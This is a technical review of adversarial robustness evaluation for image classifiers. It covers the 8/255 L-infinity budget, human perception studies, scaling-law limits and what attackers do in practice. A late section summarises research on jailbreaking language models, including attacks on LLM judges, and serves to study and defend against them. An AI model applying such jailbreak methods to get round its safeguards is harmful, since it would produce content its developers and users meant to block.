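Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Adding L-infinity training to an undefended ResNet-50 raises the unforeseen score in both versions of ImageNet-UA, so the training itself accounts for some of the transfer. Extra synthetic data raises the average ratio in MultiRobustBench for networks trained at 8/255, which makes data a plausible shared cause.

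Model size has a less consistent influence. Dai and colleagues trained four ResNets at 8/255, and the smaller two had higher competitiveness ratios than the larger two, although earlier work had found that larger networks do better under the norm they trained on. Among undefended ConvNeXt networks on ImageNet, UA2 rose with size. In the newer generation, it rose from 9.8% at 29 million weights to 19.1% at 198 million. A correlation measured across a mixed collection of models will depend on which of these influences varies most among those models.

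A suite of unforeseen attacks tests robustness to unfamiliar perturbations better than 8/255 alone, as long as defenders have not used those attacks to develop their models. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six test attacks and encourage training on others. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid defenders to use the test attacks but allow tuning on the eleven attacks outside the core set. Both restrictions are hard to enforce once the code is public. Dai and colleagues count model selection as use of an attack, so a researcher who trains ten networks and publishes the one with the best UA2 has used the test attacks, even if none of the networks trained on them.

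MultiRobustBench reports how much of its test each model's training covers. For the model ranked first by average ratio, training covers 16 of the 181 settings (8.84%), and for a network trained only at 8/255 it would cover 7. This figure accounts for the attacks used in training but not for choices that the designers made after looking at the results. Replacing attacks from time to time, as ImageNet-UA did between its two versions, makes a suite harder to tune for, but scores from different years can't then be compared. A group that keeps a few attacks private and runs them on submitted models could avoid both problems for a while.

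## Human studies of visibility and label validity at 8/255

People who defend the 8/255 budget tend to claim both that nobody can see the change and that the picture still shows the same thing, but either can be true without the other. A photograph of a horse with faint coloured speckle over it has visibly changed but still shows a horse. An attack might instead reshape the horse's head into a dog's so smoothly that someone who never saw the original would notice nothing odd.

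Robust accuracy depends on label validity but not on visibility, because the test counts any answer other than the original label as a mistake. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) judged norms by how well each one identifies nearby pictures that should have the same label as the original. Visibility matters when an attacker has to get the picture past a person who would reject anything suspicious.

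### Whether people notice the change

Much of the literature assumed that norms track what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

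Sen and colleagues then ran an experiment with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Participants started from the original and pressed a key to strengthen a fixed pattern of changes one step at a time, stopping when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any time. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

On the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to every colour value at a median of 9.5 steps, and a change confined to a central square at a median of 6. No norm can explain this, because changing more values by the same amount never makes a norm smaller. Sen and colleagues suspected that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white fur. The median participant noticed the pattern from the fast gradient sign method at about 4 steps per value, calculated from the total change.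 So 8 steps can be above or below the threshold on the same photograph, depending on the pattern.

Visibility also depends on where the changes are. On the cat, people needed a median of 62 steps to notice changes to 288 scattered red values, but only 37 when the same number of red values lay around the eyes. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, also failed to match people's judgements, as did distances between a neural network's internal features. The L3 norm came closest, though its thresholds still varied a lot.

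A larger survey tested 8/255 itself. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether bird photographs, 224 pixels square, had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and copies attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People recognised more than 80% of the 8/255 copies as altered and a majority of the 4/255 copies, but they missed nearly all the 1/255 copies, so they were probably not just calling every picture altered.

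*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a much lower detection rate. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures and identified 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Redgrave and Czajka's task was probably easier because their participants saw an example of an 8/255 change beforehand and then several versions of each bird.

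The choice of attack may explain even more of the difference. In the 2026 paper's second experiment, ten people looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. All four attacks had the same L-infinity budget, so the budget alone doesn't determine how visible an attack will be.

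*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that volunteers looking at photographs of faces altered at half the standard budget did no better than chance. Together, these results suggest that changes of 8/255 on ordinary-sized photographs are near the limit of what people notice, and that people who know what to look for often see them. The bird, face and ImageNet pictures are all much larger than CIFAR-10's, so the results do not give a threshold for CIFAR-10.

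Some recent papers describe the budget more carefully. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255, and declines to call either change imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 at 8/255, slightly below the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing. It says close inspection reveals the change in a minority of pictures, and makes "no claim of invisibility".

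### Budgets chosen by human judges

Researchers can also derive the budget from human judgement. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) had six US election-security experts look at physical adversarial examples made under several norms and at several strengths, then vote on which levels were imperceptible. The majority chose 16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and a single pixel for L0.

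These figures come from just six people and apply only to the pictures they were shown. But the same people judged every norm by the same standard, so a model's scores under two norms refer to changes that the panel considered equally hard to see. The CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 have not been matched in this way. For a robustness benchmark, the panel would also have to judge whether the picture still shows the same thing.

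### A program that spots AutoAttack

Software can also inspect images for adversarial changes. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, called AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because a simple program can detect nearly all the images it produces.

Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. It keeps the strength of each pattern and discards its position. A random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to separate attacked pictures from clean ones. Another version applies the same transform to the internal outputs of the network under attack.

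Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages for the detector whose only input is the picture. The last column is calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. An F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Budget | Attacks that fool the network | Attacked pictures the detector misses | Clean pictures it flags |
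|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8 |
| 4/255 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 2/255 | 94.4 | 10.3 | 28 |
| 1/255 | 56.4 | 26.3 | 38 |

At 8/255 no attacked picture gets through, but the detector also rejects about one clean picture in thirteen. An attacker would do better with a budget of 1/255, where about 15% of all attempts both fool the network and escape detection. Lorenz and colleagues also tried DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for small changes instead of using up a fixed budget. The detector missed 53.3% of the DeepFool pictures and 42.7% of the Carlini-Wagner pictures, which is close to chance.

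Detection also got easier as pictures got larger. On versions of ImageNet at 32, 64 and 128 pixels square, the detector missed 11.0%, 4.3% and 0.7% of the pictures AutoAttack had altered at 8/255. This supports their second argument, that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger pictures.

The experiment has two serious weaknesses as a criticism of RobustBench. The network had no defence, so changes much smaller than 8/255 could fool it, and AutoAttack used a larger budget than it needed. RobustBench ranks defended models, many of which withstand small changes, and an attacker may need most of the budget to fool them. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner pictures made against a defended model might be much easier to detect.

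The attacks also were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about it can look for a change that fools both the network and the detector, and Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined by adapting attacks in this way. The near-perfect detection rate is therefore only an upper bound on the detector's success.

Lorenz and colleagues write that AutoAttack seems to push pictures past reasonable class boundaries. Their experiment can't establish this, because a program can detect a regular pattern of noise in a picture that everyone still recognises as a horse. Testing the claim requires asking people what the pictures show.

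### Changes that alter what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people that question about MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 thumbnails. According to Sen and colleagues' summary, people could see two altered copies at the same L0, L2 or L-infinity distance from an original as different classes. Sen and colleagues objected that people notice a change in a normal-sized picture long before they would put the picture in another class. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure visibility, but asking people to name the class is the right way to test validity.

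Other studies have tested whether attacks designed for machines also mislead people. According to Bartoldson's group, whose own study is described below, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images made to fool ordinary networks lowered people's accuracy when they saw the images briefly and had to answer fast, but generally had no effect when people had enough time. Bartoldson's group also cites a paper by Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) which, according to its title, found that subtle manipulations influence both human and machine perception.

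Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by changing the network under attack. They altered 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or an adversarially trained one to compute the changes. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine animal groups, such as dog, bird and crab.

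At an L2 budget of 30, image changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With changes guided by an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When those changes were targeted at a particular wrong class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing is unlikely to explain the result.

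The likely reason is that the two networks rely on different features. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by changing patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training makes the network depend less on those patterns, so the attacker has to change features that people also use, such as outlines and fur.

An L2 budget of 30 is well above the standard L-infinity budget. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it would change each by about 20 steps, while changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of only 12.2. But with the most effective network as a guide, people already chose the intended wrong class more than 10% of the time at an L2 budget of about 9. This makes it plausible that an 8/255 attack would work, particularly against the strongest defended models, but doesn't prove it, because an L2 attack may still change some values by more than 8 steps.

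### A predicted plateau near 90%

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to learn why the best robust accuracy was only about 71% when clean accuracy was close to 100%, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of varying quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and would be 0 for a perfect match. In all they made more than 230 training runs with the TRADES loss and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test pictures from the size of the network and the data.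 With the fitted numbers filled in, their main formula is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures and F the FID. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects the third, which only better pictures can reduce. A straight line then converts loss to accuracy:

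$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

For the largest network in the fit, trained on 100 million pictures from the best generator (FID 1.65), the three loss terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They add up to 0.73, which gives a robust accuracy of 71%. Most of the loss is in the 0.56 term, which a larger network or more pictures can't reduce. With an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures of the same quality, the formula gives 84%. With perfect pictures as well, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy about 90%, which is the predicted plateau.

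Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their best model needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

The formula worked well near the data used to fit it. It predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of pictures not used in the fit. It also indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and a network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount, beat it by about a percentage point. The best model in the study had 366 million weights and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures.

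The plateau lies far outside the data and depends on the type of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two others. One has a loss floor of 0.52 with perfect pictures, which the same straight line converts to 87%. The other is a plain power law with no floor. For one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, whereas under the main formula the loss with that generator's pictures could not fall below 0.56 with any amount of computation. The runs are stronger evidence for slow progress than for a limit at 90%.

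A plateau, even if real, could come from invalid images, errors in the CIFAR-10 labels, or the limits of WideResNets trained with this loss. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore ran a study with human participants.

### Three people and 2,629 pictures

AutoAttack fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled all of these attacked pictures, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They worked at home or in the office over several days, then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, was a fourth participant and labelled the attacked versions.

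No one labelled the 7,371 pictures that the model had classified correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of them right, which gave an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full set. That figure implies that the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly on average. GPT-4 labelled 44% of them correctly.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. The often-quoted figure of 10% invalid pictures comes instead from the average human error of 9.54%.

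About 39% of the invalid pictures (roughly 284) were "deceptive": most people gave the same wrong answer as the model. In one, AutoAttack had made a horse look like a different animal. The other invalid pictures were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object. The deceptive pictures are the best evidence in the study, because people and a network would seldom agree on one of nine wrong classes by chance.

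But the attack caused only some of the human errors. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, so their accuracy on the unaltered versions was roughly 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. At that rate, they would have missed 300 to 400 of these pictures without the attack, which accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of human error and leaves about 6 for the attack.

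The way the team selected the pictures helps explain this. A model with 93.68% clean accuracy gets 632 test pictures wrong before any attack, and all of those count as failures under AutoAttack. Nearly a quarter of the 2,629 pictures were therefore ones the model already misclassified, and many were probably hard for people too.

The assumption about the other 7,371 pictures biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If people got 2% of them wrong, average human accuracy would drop by about 1.5 points, to 89%. The attack also searched for pictures that fool one network, and a search aimed at human vision might find invalid pictures near many more of the originals. The study therefore doesn't show how many test pictures have an image of another class within their 8/255 ball.

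The predicted plateau and the measured human accuracy are both close to 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues treat as support for both figures. That support seems weaker given the uncertainty in each. Another of their formulas predicts a plateau of 87%, and the human figure depends on an untested assumption about almost three quarters of the pictures. The plateau is also for accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

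The study is much stronger evidence for the simpler claim that some changes within the budget alter an image's true label. RobustBench chose its thresholds on the understanding that no allowed change does this, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to show otherwise, despite the wide gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. In one example, even the weaker ten-step attack used in training turned a horse into a picture that could pass for a dog.

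### Reading scores under a ceiling

If people would score about 90%, a model that scores 74% is 16 points below human performance and 26 below a perfect score. Small differences between models also mean less as scores approach 90%. To score well above that, a model would have to keep answering "horse" for pictures that people see as dogs, which is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

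The ceiling seems unlikely to change the ranking much at today's scores. A model that scores 60% fails on thousands of pictures that people can still label, so it could improve to 70% on valid pictures alone. Gaps of a point or two among the leading models are more doubtful, since a few hundred invalid pictures could account for them.

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the 727 invalid pictures from the benchmark. This raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

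Removing a fixed list of pictures would also favour the model that produced the list, because it misclassified all 727 of them. Suppose a second model also classifies 7,371 of the original 10,000 pictures correctly, but 200 of those are on the list. The two models tie on the full test, but on the shorter one the second model would score 77.3%, more than 2 points below the first. Its 200 lost answers may well have been valid, because AutoAttack makes a different altered picture for each model, and the ones it made for the second model may still have looked like the original class.

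A fairer test would have people check the altered pictures separately for each leading model. To estimate the ceiling properly, researchers would need participants from outside the team, a random sample that includes pictures the model got right, and the unaltered versions as a baseline. A sample of 1,000 test pictures would give the share of invalid ones to within about 2 percentage points. Repeating the test at 4/255 and 6/255 would show whether a smaller budget avoids the problem. Comparing models of different strength would show whether the share grows as defences improve, as the experiments by Gaziv's group suggest it might.

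## Attacks seen in practice and the case for a simplified problem

The attacker in the 8/255 test has to start from a random picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would plausibly attack this way, where the changes had to go unnoticed, and found none. The five researchers included Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had introduced the L-infinity limit.

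### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with undetectable changes | None found |
| A given picture with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a real input | Passing guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
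| Anything with a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer has no original picture to stay close to and can design the whole image to get past the filter.

Papers on defences often mention other scenarios, most commonly a stop sign with tiny changes that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars also have to cope with signs blown down by the wind, so their designers can't rely on perfect sign recognition. In another scenario, a bank's machine misreads a cheque as a larger amount. If a teller sees the true amount on the cheque, the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it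 would with an ordinary forgery, so forgery may work better.

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the "test set attack", someone submits unaltered pictures and hopes for a mistake. Mądry's network gets 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, compared with 4.8% for the same kind of network with ordinary training, so it is more than twice as vulnerable to this attack.

Goodfellow argued in a dissenting view added to the paper that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He also argued that developers should weigh accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures by how often they expect an attacker. Under AutoAttack, Mądry's network scores 44.0% and an ordinary one about zero. On those figures, the defended network gives more correct answers overall once attackers alter about 15% of the pictures, provided they stay within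 the 8/255 budget.

Attackers who ignore the L-infinity budget may do much better. Gilmer's group attacked the MNIST network from Mądry's group, which nobody had yet broken at its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They changed background pixels by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. It required no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

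Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that these scenarios are only sketches, and their failure to find an example in 2018 doesn't prove that none exists. Subtlety often helps an attacker, because a subtle attack can be easier to deny or usable for longer. But an attacker who prefers subtlety but doesn't need it can still use a cruder attack, which the 8/255 test doesn't cover.

### Evidence from deployed systems

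In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a working product that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers report that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple, decades-old tricks. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

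This sample may leave out the most successful attacks because of how such a detector sorts pages. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that measures how closely a page resembles the websites of known brands. It blocks close imitations, lets through pages with little resemblance, and sends the rest to the company's staff. If the 2022 detector worked the same way, the 9,000 pages all came from the middle group. A fully successful gradient attack would have lowered the resemblance score enough for the detector to let the page through, so the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such attacks, and they call for better forensic methods.

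Draganovic and colleagues also showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded the detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, while most people easily spotted others. A phisher needs the victim to believe that the page belongs to the brand, and the victim has no unaltered copy to compare it with. A norm limit on the distance from some original would therefore poorly describe what the phisher has to achieve.

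Attackers also face whole systems. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block attacks that rely on many attempts. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-placed team used 608 but submitted first, so an attacker who is paying for people's time might well prefer its approach. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

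Surveys suggest that many practitioners don't see evasion, the use of altered inputs to fool a deployed model, as a pressing problem. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) lists the reasons respondents to that survey gave for calling evasion irrelevant: they controlled access to the data, it didn't apply to their use of machine learning, or they doubted that anyone would attack.

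A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence about how often attacks happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a report on interviews with 28 organisations, concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their machine-learning systems, and a company can't report what it doesn't detect. The same problem affects the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 incidents in March 2026 according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, for network intrusion, the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, but it cites Apruzzese's group and adds no new search.

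An attacker who doesn't compute gradients might still find a harmful small change by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this argument and assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same search with random guesses in place of gradients. The title of Apruzzese's paper is therefore a weak objection to the 8/255 test. Phishers who succeed by using pages unlike anything in the training data are a bigger problem for the test.

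### The case for a toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors intended small Lp changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, not as a description of real attackers, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

Scoring is easy because every altered image within the norm ball is given the original's label. If a person has labelled the original as a horse, and no allowed change can turn it into something else, a program can score any number of altered copies without more human labelling. Nobody has an equally simple rule for identifying every picture that still shows a horse. A precise limit also makes claims easier to refute. Gilmer's group counted 18 defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than reported. Without fixed rules, the designers of those defences could have replied that the attacks didn't count.

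There is also a simple argument for calling this kind of robustness "necessary but not sufficient", as Croce and colleagues do. An attacker who may change a photograph in any way that leaves the horse recognisable may also change every pixel value by a few steps, so a defence that fails against these small changes also fails against the stronger attacker.

Some reasons for studying the problem don't depend on an attacker. Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a separate measure of progress, because a network that beats people at ordinary classification can drop to random guessing under changes that would hardly affect a person. Croce and colleagues list uses such as adapting a trained network to a new task, interpreting what it has learned, and stabilising the training of image generators. These are good reasons to study robust networks, but they don't show that a few more points of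 robust accuracy at 8/255 make a network more useful for any of these purposes, which would need a separate test for each use.

### When "necessary" holds

The argument that robustness within the norm ball is necessary works if the real attacker can make every change in the ball, but often they can't. A malware author needs a working program, and a small change to the numbers a detector extracts may not correspond to any program that runs. Someone facing a camera can alter their face but not individual pixels. Even an attacker who can edit every pixel has to find the harmful change, which may be impossible without a copy of the model or many attempts. A classifier also hasn't failed if it changes its answer on one of the invalid pictures from the CIFAR-10 labelling study.

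Even where the attacker can make all these changes, robustness to them is necessary only for complete robustness, which no defence has. A copyright filter that learns to recognise cropped videos becomes more useful against pirates who crop, even if its score at 8/255 stays at zero. Gilmer's group praises an older spam filter for a similar reason. Its designers noticed spammers misspelling telltale words and built it to handle the misspellings, though it still made errors in the worst case. Among image classifiers, the undefended DINOv2 network did better on ImageNet-UA than several networks with far higher L-infinity robustness. So failure on the simple problem does not reliably predict which of two imperfect defences will do better on a harder one.

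Attackers adapt, however. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that they choose the method that works with the fewest resources, which today seems to be something crude. If filters learn to stop the crude methods, small calculated changes may take the fewest resources of the methods that still work, particularly if someone packages them in a tool that others can use. Robustness to small changes could then become necessary where it isn't now. This is a good reason to keep working on it, but it doesn't justify treating a score at 8/255 as a measure of present security.

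### Harder problems without a norm ball

Much of the field has since moved from image classifiers to large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position* (2025) that this shift has made progress harder to achieve and to measure. They describe robustness to Lp changes as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, even though its rules were unusually clear.

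The main comparison is with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is "harmful", and people disagree about what is harmful. Limiting how much an attacker can change the prompt also makes no sense, because the model should never produce the content, whatever the prompt. Text consists of discrete symbols, so gradients are a poor guide to better attacks, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches do.

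Scoring is also harder because researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model can make mistakes or be successfully attacked itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat the first team's test.

Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they want to expose a real vulnerability or gain scientific understanding. Researchers can expose a vulnerability by demonstrating a clearly harmful attack, without formally defining harm. For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend choosing a narrow, well-defined problem, as the Lp researchers did. They argue that if the field can't solve problems like that, it has little hope of solving broader ones.

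They also present the opposing view that the field could have set itself toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix, but was right to take on the real problem instead. The history of the Lp problem gives this view some support. Gilmer's group observed in 2018 that the best solutions trained directly on the measured attack and didn't seem to generalise to others. A fixed-prefix benchmark could likewise produce years of reproducible gains against fixed-length prefixes but little progress against other jailbreaks. Clear rules make progress measurable, but researchers still have to check that it matters outside the benchmark.

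### Resilience instead of a fixed set of attacks

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a new goal, adversarial resilience, in which a defence also includes a way to update the model quickly after someone finds a new attack. They doubt that any single model can withstand every attack, because new kinds keep appearing and the best model in MultiRobustBench did very badly in its worst case.

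Let $K_t$ be the set of attacks known to the attacker at time t, and suppose that a new one appears at time t′. If $M$ is the model in use at the time shown by its subscript and $L$ is its error under a set of attacks, the definition requires

$$L(M_{t'},K_t)\le\delta_k,\qquad L(M_{t'},K_{t'})\le\delta_u,\qquad L(M_{t'+\Delta t},K_{t'})\le\delta_k$$

The model must resist the old attacks, have at least some resistance to a new one when it arrives, and reach the stricter error limit $\delta_k$ on all attacks, old and new, within a short time $\Delta t$. The looser limit $\delta_u$ allows a temporary drop in robustness. Error on unaltered inputs must also stay low throughout.

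Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments give an idea of how close current methods come. Suppose a company uses Engstrom's L-infinity model and L1 attacks appear. The model's error at 8/255 is 49.1%, but it rises to at least 95.0% when L1 attacks are included. Three epochs of retraining reduce the error under both attacks to 56.6%. The recovery is quick, but it meets the definition only if the company can accept errors on more than half the attacked pictures. The company also knows how the new attack works, which makes this an easier case that Dai and colleagues call continual adaptive robustness. For full resilience, the company would have to learn from the altered inputs alone.

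Resilience still requires precise threat models, since someone has to measure the error under each set of attacks. A more serious problem is that the defender has to notice an attack before responding to it. A slow response may be good enough for spam, where each failure does little harm and attackers send millions of messages, but it is much less useful when a single intruder gets past a face-recognition camera.

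The phishing detector Draganovic's group describes already works somewhat like this. Staff check the pages it classifies with low confidence, and the company uses those pages to develop better detectors. But a phishing page that the detector classifies as legitimate with high confidence never reaches the staff, so the company would have to learn of it some other way, perhaps from a victim.
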